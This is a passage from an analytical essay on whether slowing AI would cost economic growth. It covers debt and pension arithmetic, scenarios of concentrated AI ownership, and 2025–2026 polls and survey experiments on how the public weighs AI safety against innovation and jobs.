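where r is the interest rate and g is now the growth rate of the whole economy, both after inflation. The primary deficit is what the government borrows before it pays any interest, as a share of output.

A country that owes 100% of its yearly output, pays 2% interest and has no primary deficit will keep its debt ratio at 100% if it grows at 2%. If it grows at 1%, the ratio reaches 122% after twenty years. To keep the ratio at 100%, the government would need higher taxes or lower spending worth about 1% of output every year.

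But a pause might lower interest rates as well as growth. The ten-year US Treasury rate has risen by roughly one percentage point over the past year. Baker reports a common view that AI spending accounts for most of that rise, though he isn't sure he agrees. If ending the boom lowered both interest rates and growth by a percentage point, the debt ratio would be no worse. The AI boom hurts public budgets if it raises interest rates without raising growth, which was Frey's concern.

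Pensions depend on growth in a different way, because in many countries today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose there are three workers for each pensioner and the average pension is 45% of the average wage, so workers must pay 15% of their wages. Thirty years later, there are only two workers for each pensioner. If pensions have risen only with prices, and wages have grown by 2% a year, the contribution falls to 12.4%. If wages have grown by 1% a year, it rises to 16.7%. With slow growth, the government has to choose between higher contributions and lower pensions.

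If pensions rise with wages instead, the contribution goes up to 22.5% whatever the growth rate. Growth makes pensions affordable only to the extent that pensioners don't share in it. Pension contributions also usually come out of wages, so if AI raised output by replacing workers, the pension fund could run short even while the economy boomed. Governments would need to tax profits more heavily to use that growth to pay for pensions.

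In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) says he thinks this pressure already shapes policy. He argues that welfare obligations in rich countries have become largely unsustainable, that this partly explains the rise of populism, and that policymakers are desperate for new technology to rescue them. A government in that position will find it hard to limit AI even if its voters want limits.

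### Growth for a few

Carvalho does not conclude that governments should hurry. He explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which their need for growth leads them to exempt AI companies from ordinary laws. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and much of the rest of the economy. Eventually they can punish a country by denying it access to the systems its businesses depend on.

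In this scenario the owners of AI also stop needing other people. Carvalho argues that democratic and egalitarian institutions rest partly on mutual dependence, because the rich have needed workers to produce goods and soldiers to fight. If AI and robots could do both, elites would have less reason to pay for public education and no reason to support a basic income for people without jobs. He thinks growth might never accelerate, since people who expect AI to outperform them may stop learning skills. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he hopes AI will bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom".

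Carvalho offers reasoning rather than evidence, and his worst case requires machines that can replace nearly everyone. Unless AI advanced very fast, voters would also have many years to tax or break up the companies before losing their bargaining power. But growth can fail to produce tolerance in less extreme cases. Baker said of the third quarter of 2026 that growth is good "but most people are not seeing it". Growth in Friedman's sense requires most people to gain, so a pause that stopped profits from rising while wages were flat would not reduce it.

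The same point changes the result of Jones's model, in which everybody's consumption grows at the same rate. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, an average American should accept the gamble only if AI raises her own consumption by more than 6% a year. If the economy grows at 10% but her share of the gains gives her 2%, she should want to stop at once, while a shareholder who faces the same risk but whose wealth is growing at 20% may reasonably want to continue.

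A pause would not by itself change who gets the gains when AI development resumes. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, supplemented by changes to political institutions, and governments could pursue both without a pause. The extra time would help only if governments used it for these reforms, and a pause that protected the leading companies could leave the gains more concentrated.

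## What people choose when AI safety is set against growth

Pausing AI could protect people from it but also leave them poorer than they might have been. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in 2026 and found that most wanted it to slow down. They learned much less about what people would give up to slow it, because many of their questions included no tradeoff.

### How many Americans want slower AI

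The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

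The centre also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said this of growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on growing the economy and competing with China.

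People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important without choosing between them. The ratings still suggest that growth matters to most Americans, but that protecting workers matters to more of them. They also suggest that some people care a lot about growth but not about innovation, so a question about sacrificing innovation may not show how people feel about sacrificing growth.

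In other polls, people also wanted AI to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. In a poll for the Economist from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

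Three weeks later, YouGov put these figures at 65%, 22% and 1%. There is no good evidence that opinion changed between the two polls. In the second, 12% of people gave none of the three answers, while in the first nearly everyone chose one. Among those who did choose in the second poll, 74% said too quickly. That poll had a sample of 1,604 adult citizens and a margin of error of 3.5 points.

### Questions that name a price

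Regulation is very popular when a question doesn't mention its cost. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI should be more or less regulated. Three-quarters wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. These answers don't show how much people would give up for regulation, because "more" could come from someone who would accept a deep recession to control AI or someone who would not give up ten dollars.

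In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping America ahead of China, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. But many people already think AI is moving too fast, and for them slower development is a benefit rather than a drawback.

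*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling firm Change Research. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive abroad. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans supported the rules less than Democrats did, but more Republicans favored them than opposed them.

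In the 2025 survey, a majority of voters also wanted America to stay ahead in AI and to slow China down. But the 2026 question presented losing the lead as a possibility, so respondents who doubted that rules would help China could choose rules without feeling that they were giving anything up.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, ran a poll for itself on 10 and 11 June and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and made them choose one policy from each pair it presented.

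| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was standards. The ban would have lasted until research proved the systems safe, so it was effectively a pause with no fixed end. Voters preferred the pause to no regulation by more than three to one, and standards to the pause by the same margin, so a campaigner for a pause and an AI company could each truthfully cite a result in their favor.

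The wording probably increased support for the standards. The option with standards mentioned preventing people from using AI to make bioweapons and preventing AI from escaping human control, while the option without regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. In other questions, voters preferred focusing on safety review over focusing on AI's opportunities by 69% to 19%, and preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs over a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%.

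The institute got even higher figures when it asked people whether they agreed with a single statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one included no reason to disagree.

Slower AI, less competitive companies and a Chinese lead might all eventually make Americans poorer, but a person can accept all three without imagining that her own pay will rise more slowly. To test Friedman's argument, a pollster would have to ask about a loss of income directly, for example by asking whether people would support a rule that left someone earning $50,000 with $500 less next year than she would otherwise have had. The pollster would also have to vary the amount to show how large a loss changes people's minds.

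Climate surveys suggest that the majorities for AI rules could shrink considerably if the question stated how much growth would be lost. In the rich countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, far more people called climate change an important problem than supported a carbon tax. Support for AI rules could hold up better, because lost growth, unlike a carbon tax, doesn't appear on a bill.

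### Many Americans do not expect AI to make them richer

People will see slowing AI as a loss to the economy only if they expect AI to bring growth. In the spring of 2026, 32% of Americans told YouGov that AI would make the average worker more productive, and 31% said it would make workers less productive. The rest expected no effect or were not sure. Americans were far more pessimistic about jobs, with 64% expecting AI to reduce the total number and 7% expecting an increase. By early June, more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, according to YouGov.

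In YouGov's May poll, 64% said AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely. Of those who thought shared gains unlikely, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, while 55% of those who thought them likely were optimistic.

This would explain why people choose slower AI so readily in polls. Economists who expect AI to raise growth see a pause as a sacrifice, but most voters do not think they would lose anything. The claim that stagnant societies will resent limits on AI depends on people believing that AI will bring growth and that some of it will reach them, and most Americans in 2026 seem to believe neither.

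These beliefs could change. If AI visibly raised wages for a few years, people would come to expect the gains, and support for a limit that took them away might fall. Doubts about AI's gains and support for rules are both common in the polls, but the polls do not show whether the same people hold both views or whether the doubts cause the support. A person may want AI regulated because she fears losing control of it, and be pessimistic about her income for other reasons.

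Age might help to separate these explanations, because young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older Americans. If zero-sum thinking makes people want limits, young people should be the most eager to slow AI, but polls conflict on whether they are. In the September poll, Fortune reports, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. YouGov found the opposite in the May poll, with 79% of those aged 65 and over saying AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute also found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

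Six in ten adults under 30 told YouGov they were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, a higher share than among older people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI and jobs. But young people were also the most likely to believe that everyone would gain from AI. Both answers make sense, since young people have more working years at risk and more years in which to benefit. Neither fits neatly with the idea that a slow economy has taught them to expect nothing.

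### Jobs against privacy and fairness in five countries

Polls that offer two fixed options cannot show which part of an option people like. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of options with several features that vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature changes the choice.

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) describes a 2019 experiment with 932 people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and decided which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven ways: whether they threatened the jobs of people like the respondent, whether they created new jobs in the wider economy, how they treated private data, whether they discriminated, how easy they were to understand, what field they worked in, and whether they made choices between people and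 things.

The table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to the chance that people would ban an algorithm, compared with an otherwise similar one without the feature.

| Feature | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk to the respondent's job | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
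| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The job risk figure for India refers to a "somewhat high" risk. Chance could easily explain the results for data in Chile and for discrimination in China and India.

New jobs in the economy almost completely offset the threat to the respondent's own job. If the effects add up, an algorithm that both threatened the respondent's job and created new jobs elsewhere would be two points more likely to face a ban in Germany and three points less likely in Britain. Respondents therefore do not seem to think that others can gain only at their expense. They may have cared about other people's jobs, or hoped to get one of the new jobs themselves, as the drivers in Hirschman's tunnel hope that their lane will move next.

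Economic benefits did not outweigh people's objections to an algorithm they thought was wrong. Ehret calculated how willing respondents would be to ban one that passed on private data without consent, discriminated, chose between people and money, and was impossible to understand. Even if it created jobs and threatened none, people in none of the five countries were less willing than average to ban it, and Germans were more willing. If an algorithm had none of these faults but threatened people's jobs and created no others, Germans were less willing than average to ban it, and people in the other four countries were about as willing as average.

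A government that defends unregulated AI with promises of growth might therefore persuade fewer people than one that first dealt with privacy and discrimination. Offering compensation might not persuade people either. Ehret cites earlier research in which people preferred restrictions on technology to government redistribution of income.

The experiment had fewer than 200 people per country on average, all from opt-in online panels, and the Indian respondents were mostly urban, educated men. It also took place before most people had used a chatbot. Because respondents had to ban one algorithm in each pair, the results show which features make people more willing to ban an algorithm, but not how many people would ban one if they could also choose to ban neither. The experiment also didn't mention growth. People usually associate growth with jobs, but AI could produce a lot of growth while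 destroying jobs.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger conjoint experiment in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, and showed each person nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare.

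Each proposal had three features. Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. A proposal's purpose mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules or whether the rules were international. Both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs people compared, so the 12.5-point difference understates their preference for safety. The result implies that when the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time.

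The last column of the table shows how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation, in points | Implied share choosing safety when purposes differed | Agreement that AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 69% | 5.5 |
| Germany | 21 | 68% | 5.3 |
| United States | 17 | 65% | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14 | 62% | 5.1 |
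| Brazil | 9 | 58% | 5.3 |
| India | 3 | 53% | 4.8 |
| China | 1 | 51% | 5.6 |

In India and China, the advantage was too small to rule out chance. The estimate for China is fairly precise, so the true advantage there is unlikely to exceed 3 points, while in India it could be as much as 6 points.

About 39% of choices favored innovation over safety, a much larger minority than in most of the American polls. Respondents could not answer "not sure", which may explain part of the difference. The introductions to the questions were also more balanced. Before the workplace questions, for example, respondents read that some people see AI as a path to productivity and economic growth while others fear it will replace many jobs. Safety still led by 12 points in that part of the experiment.

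This experiment comes closer than the American polls to setting safety against growth, but respondents read about growth as a possible benefit of AI, and nobody told them that choosing safety would reduce it. They also chose between two kinds of regulation, one of which would promote innovation. People gave both kinds average ratings above the middle of the scale, and safety raised a proposal's rating by only about a fifth of a point out of seven. The experiment shows that people put safety first, but many would also like innovation.

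People who expected AI to harm them preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The advantage of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. Such people are better placed to profit from AI, through investments or more productive work, so they may have seen more benefit in innovation.

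The researchers did not plan the comparison between income groups, and it may partly reflect differences between countries. Nearly half of the Indian respondents had high incomes, compared with about one in eight of the British ones, and Indian respondents cared less about choosing safety over innovation. People on the left and the right had similar preferences about all three features, so support for safety does not appear to simply reflect general hostility to business.

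### Are people in fast-growing countries keener on AI?

People in China and India had the weakest preference for safety in the seven-country experiment. Both economies have grown much faster than those of Britain and Germany for decades. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also reports that people in both countries are often more positive about AI than people elsewhere.

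These results are the opposite of what the simplest version of the growth argument predicts. If stagnation made people desperate for growth, the British and the Germans should want innovation, and the Chinese should feel secure enough to choose safety. The results fit better with the idea that people in stagnant countries expect little from AI and want protection from it. Hirschman's tunnel effect would predict the same result, because after decades in which nearly everyone in China has become better off, a Chinese worker has some reason to treat other people's gains from AI as good news.

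The countries also differ in income, and poorer people may need growth more. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may prefer growth from technology because their countries are at an earlier stage of development and have large AI industries. Comparing China with Brazil and South Africa helps a little to separate the effects of income and growth. The World Bank puts all three in the same income group, but Brazil and South Africa have grown far more slowly, and their people preferred safety by 9 and 14 points, compared with 1 point in China. Among the three rich countries, America has grown fastest and has the weakest preference for safety. The pattern fits growth in both groups, but with only three countries in each, it could easily be a coincidence.

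Many other things could produce the same ranking. Nearly half of the Indian respondents were under 35, compared with a quarter of the Germans. China is an autocracy that promotes AI, and its citizens may have heard fewer warnings about AI or been less willing to repeat them. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk, and across the seven countries combined, people who saw less risk had a weaker preference for safety.

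The quality of answers also varied between countries. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully, compared with 29% in South Africa. Careless answers make any preference look weaker, so the true Indian preference for safety may be stronger than measured. Careless answers cannot explain the Chinese result, since only 31% of Chinese respondents failed the question, and the overall findings hardly changed when the researchers excluded everyone who failed.

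Growth is also unlikely to have had this effect by making people's thinking less zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues found a link between economic growth during childhood and zero-sum answers, but it is much too weak to explain why the British prefer safety by 22 points and the Chinese by 1.

People with a weak preference for safety can still support limits on AI. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, and they had the strongest preference for governments rather than technology firms to write the rules. They may want the state to direct AI towards growth as well as to control it. If the Chinese government decided to restrict AI, it might meet less resistance than the comparison with Britain suggests.

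Comparing people within one country would be a better test, because they share a government and a national economy. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how satisfied they were with their country's economy and their household's finances, but did not compare the choices of satisfied and dissatisfied people. Ehret asked how people expected their living standards to change, but used the answers as a control instead of comparing optimists with pessimists. If the pessimists in each country supported safety most strongly, that would be evidence that growth expectations matter.

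Repeating the survey in China would help too. Growth there has slowed much since the early 2000s and may slow further. If Hirschman was right that people lose their tolerance when they stop expecting to get ahead themselves, Chinese support for innovation over safety should weaken, even if incomes remain far higher than they were a generation ago.

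## Experiments that tell people who gains and who loses from AI

Unlike polls, experiments can test whether doubts about who will gain from AI make people want to limit it, because researchers choose at random who hears about AI's winners and losers.

People who learn that AI will hurt people like them can ask for compensation or for restrictions that prevent the harm. Aina Gallego and colleagues drew this distinction in a study based on a large Spanish survey. They pointed out that slowing technology could reduce growth more than redistribution would, but politicians may still offer to slow it if voters prefer that. A government could let AI advance and share the proceeds if telling people who gains and who loses mainly raises support for compensation. But if it mainly raises support for restriction, resentment about who gains could slow growth.

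### A factory buys new technology

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, carried out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Everyone read about a manufacturing firm introducing new computer-based technology, but the researchers varied what people learned about the technology's effects.

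One group read only about the costs, in a passage written like a news story. In it, an employee of 20 years predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A second group read that some jobs would disappear and others would appear, and that the firm's prices could fall. The third group, two-thirds of the sample, saw four tables of gains and losses with randomly varied numbers, and no group read only about benefits.

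Respondents then rated how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 among people who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read a general account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw figures. Mentioning benefits made automation seem fairer, but the general account had about three times the effect of the figures.

The figures may have been worse than people had imagined. In the average table, the firm hired 67 high-skilled workers and dismissed 100 low-skilled ones, while high-skilled pay rose by 38% and low-skilled pay fell by 25%. The tables also showed that technical specialists would gain and factory workers would lose, which the general account did not specify. Magistro and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because respondents were no more sensitive to low-skilled job losses than to high-skilled job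 gains, and less educated people did not react differently. But this test is indirect, because everyone who saw the figures also learned who would lose.

Price affected fairness ratings more than anything else in the tables. The average rating was 3.52 when the price of the firm's product halved, compared with 3.19 when it stayed the same. Ratings fell when more jobs disappeared or low-skilled pay dropped further, but bigger raises for high-skilled workers made no difference. Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, which is more people than a new job for a data specialist helps. A government that wanted people to accept AI might therefore do better to point to cheaper goods than to well-paid new jobs.

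None of this changed what people wanted the government to do. The table shows average support for eight policies on a scale from 1 to 5, based on figures from Magistro and colleagues.

| Policy | Support after reading only about costs | Change with a general account of costs and benefits | Change with figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| More social spending on laid-off workers | 3.66 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
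| Basic income | 3.54 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 3.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tax on companies that replace workers with machines | 3.51 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Fewer unskilled immigrants | 3.55 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Trade barriers | 3.27 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Fewer skilled immigrants | 3.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four policies are forms of compensation. Only the tax restricts technology, while the last three restrict immigration or trade. Chance could explain every change in the table, and the estimates are precise enough that a change of more than about a sixth of a point is unlikely. The researchers had expected people who read only about costs to want more protection for existing jobs, but those readers did not.

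However, the experiment had no group that read nothing about automation. All three groups read about job losses, which might have raised their support for a tax on machines equally. The researchers also asked about policies only once, after the last table, so they could not test whether people who expect cheaper goods want fewer restrictions.

### A politician's story about AI

A later experiment did include a group that received no message. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician about automation and AI. In an optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In a pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs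 and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer.

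The effects on policy preferences were weaker and less consistent. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution and for constraints on big technology companies, such as stricter regulation or breaking them up. Even the optimistic statement did this, so people may have been reacting to the topic more than to the message. The table shows how much support for each policy depended on the message. Each number is support among people given the pessimistic statement minus support among those given the optimistic one, in percentage points.

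| Country | Tax on robots | Constraints on big technology companies | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +4.5 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Germany | +1.3 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Italy | +5.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 |

Only the robot tax consistently gained support from pessimism. Across the three countries combined, that gap in support is too large to attribute to chance, while the gaps for the other policies are small and point in different directions. A robot tax can both restrict and compensate, because it discourages firms from replacing workers and raises money that a government could pay to the workers they replace. The survey did not ask which of these people had in mind, so the result does not establish that distributional framing favours restriction over compensation.

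Each statement also combined a forecast with a promise, so a respondent who wanted a robot tax after reading the pessimistic version may have concluded for herself that workers needed protection or may have followed the politician's lead.

The researchers also measured whether people would act on their views. They offered optimistic, pessimistic and balanced petitions on Change.org, and about 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced people's willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement did not significantly increase it. The pessimistic statement did make people over 65 about 8 points more likely to choose the pessimistic petition, though the researchers compared many groups, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

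The researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining effect of the statements on the policies they wanted. This is not surprising, since respondents had read only a single page of text, around the time of an American presidential election and the fall of the German government. A party or campaign that repeated the message for a year might have a lasting effect, but this experiment did not test that.

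### Other people's jobs and one's own

Battiston and colleagues gave people information about workers in general. They describe an experiment by Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025) that instead showed workers videos of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, doing the task that people in their occupation do most often. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for redistribution. People who watch AI do their own work seem to think more about controlling the technology than about the welfare state.

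In an earlier US experiment, by contrast, researchers told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed how much taxation and how many government handouts the workers wanted. They also became more likely to say they would join a union to protect their jobs, but no more interested in retraining or changing occupation. The results may differ because the percentage in this experiment made people think about losing their income, while the video in the other made them think about the machine. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in date, policy questions and the technology they described.

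News about when AI will arrive seems to matter less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told American adults that human-level AI could be only a few years away. Those who also read about the rapid progress of systems such as ChatGPT expected automation somewhat sooner, but the policies they wanted hardly changed, perhaps because an abstract warning about the future is easy to set aside. Using AI doesn't seem to increase support for protecting workers either. In July 2023, about a thousand British adults did realistic work tasks, some with generative AI and some without. Battiston and colleagues cite the results as consistent with their own finding that bad news about AI does not raise support for policies that protect workers.

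Good news about who gains from a technology can make people less inclined to restrict it, but perhaps not if they feel threatened by it. *Luddite or technophile?*, an experiment in Britain and Sweden, found that people became more willing to speed up technological change when they thought its benefits would be widely shared, but mainly if their jobs were relatively safe from automation. People worried about their jobs wanted both restrictions on technology and compensation, especially in Britain, where workers have weaker protection than in Sweden.

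This result bears most directly on whether sharing AI's gains would preserve consent for growth. It suggests that a believable promise to share them would help, as Hirschman would have expected, since people who are doing well find it easier to believe that their turn will come. But people with vulnerable jobs responded least, and they are probably the people a government would most need the promise to persuade. They may find existing protection more convincing than a share of future profits.

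People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans research findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings made people less worried, but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs about the future of work. An average effect near zero can therefore result from large changes that cancel out. Battiston and colleagues found that their statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one made optimists worry about jobs. People's views of AI in 2024 were apparently more open to persuasion than French views of the carbon dividend.

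### Warning people about lost growth

When someone argues for limiting technology, opponents usually reply that limits would hurt the economy. Kuo and Gallego (2023) tested the two arguments against each other in *Public Support for technology regulation*. In March and April 2023, they surveyed 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland.

Respondents judged six policies. One would give unions or workers more say over new technology, another would make it harder for firms to adopt machines that reduce pay or jobs, and a third would raise taxes and regulation on firms whose software or robots do their workers' tasks. The others would regulate digital monitoring at work, regulate platform companies such as Uber, and raise taxes on large online retailers. Each policy had four versions. One only described the policy, and the others added whom it would protect, how it might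 harm the economy, or both. For the first two policies, the added text said that the rule could protect older and less educated workers, or that it could reduce growth and make the respondent's country less competitive.

People generally supported the policies. Learning whom a policy would protect raised support slightly, while learning about its economic cost lowered support by more. When people read both arguments, the effects added up to a net drop in support. The results were similar in all five countries.

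This is the best experimental evidence that people care about the economic costs of restrictions, and it supports the claim that voters will resist limits on AI that slow growth. But the warning mentioned growth for only two of the six policies. For the other four, it mentioned higher prices or poorer service, and Magistro and colleagues' respondents cared most about prices. Some of the effect may therefore come from dislike of higher prices rather than concern for growth.

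The policies would also protect only a minority, such as translators or older employees, while the economic warning was about slower growth or higher prices, which could affect anyone. The warning was therefore also a distributional frame, because it presented respondents as possible losers. People in occupations at greater risk from technology were no more likely to support the policies, and learning that a policy would protect such workers did not clearly persuade them more than others. People's level of worry seemed to matter more than their occupational risk.

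Kuo and Gallego tested support only for restrictions, so they could not compare it with support for compensation. They also never told people that the owners of technology would get rich from it. This claim is the most likely to provoke zero-sum thinking, and none of the experiments described here tested it on its own.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, have registered a trial that comes closer. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three short videos in June 2026. Each video explains how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. The researchers will measure support for redistribution and AI regulation separately, which most earlier experiments did not do cleanly. Half the participants will also read that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that rich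 households own most of these assets.

The trial registry lists no results yet. The results will not show whether resentment of AI's owners raises support for limits, because participants read about ownership only after answering the questions on AI regulation, just before questions on wealth inequality and taxes on capital. The videos could affect support for regulation, but with about 500 people watching each one, the trial could easily miss effects as small as those that Battiston and colleagues found.

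### Who wants compensation and who wants restriction

People may already be dividing into supporters of restriction and supporters of compensation. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two other researchers asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect prices, product quality, jobs and workers' skills. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions similarly, they found four sets of beliefs.

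A large group saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. This group favoured policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, while optimists preferred adaptation. Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that delaying could mean heavy regulation or a ban on some systems, while adaptation could mean retraining or financial help for people who change industries.

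If this is right, compensation appeals most to people who are already comfortable with AI. AI companies that offer to share their gains may then fail to reassure many of the people they most need to win over, who want their jobs to stay as they are. The division looks less sharp in the British and Swedish experiment, where worried people wanted both compensation and job protection.

Borwein and colleagues also found that beliefs about AI followed party lines. They think politicians could easily exploit this. Their study does not show that beliefs about AI cause people's policy preferences, because a person's party may shape both. A draft was already circulating in 2024, so the survey predates the rapid advances of the past two years.

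Battiston and colleagues found less reason to worry about polarisation. Their statements had similar effects on people of different political views, and people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement and were still willing to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced petition. The researchers think this helps to explain why parties had said so little about AI, since populists saw a mostly moderate public and nobody knew who would gain or lose in the long term. The two studies are compatible, because voters can hold different beliefs for years before a party gives them a reason to fight about them.

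Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The two groups had different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers, and these led them to prefer different policies. Magistro, Borwein and Alvarez have begun a two-year project to track such beliefs among Americans (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). The project could show whether the division grows as the parties take positions on AI.

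### Populist messages about AI

Blue Rose Research, an American firm that tests political messages for Democrats, thinks the time for such a fight has come. Its March 2026 slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, rank AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The firm argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one problem, in which an elite uses new technology to take even more from everyone else.

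Some of its polling supports this. In December 2025, 64% of Americans agreed that things in America were rigged for the elite, and 61% said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. In March, 56% distrusted leaders in government and technology who said that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, while 36% trusted them. 67% distrusted the claim that AI would not cause widespread job losses. The March answers show how little people trust these leaders, but not necessarily that people believe the opposite of what the leaders say. A person may distrust a technology executive on principle and still expect to gain from AI.

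According to the slides, 58% of respondents said helping workers who lose their jobs to AI should be the more important priority for the government, while 20% chose giving technology companies incentives to innovate. The figures were 50% and 24% among Donald Trump's voters, and 67% and 15% among Kamala Harris's voters.

The wording made the second option hard to choose. The first offered new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, "even if that means limiting the amount" that companies could profit from AI. The second offered American leadership in AI, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents who wanted innovation therefore also had to accept job losses, while the first option involved no sacrifice for ordinary people. Neither option mentioned slowing AI, so the result is evidence of support for compensation but provides little evidence about support for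 limits.

Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In January, Blue Rose Research asked people how they felt about AI's long-term impact on society; 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. In the same set of surveys, it asked about the future development of AI, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

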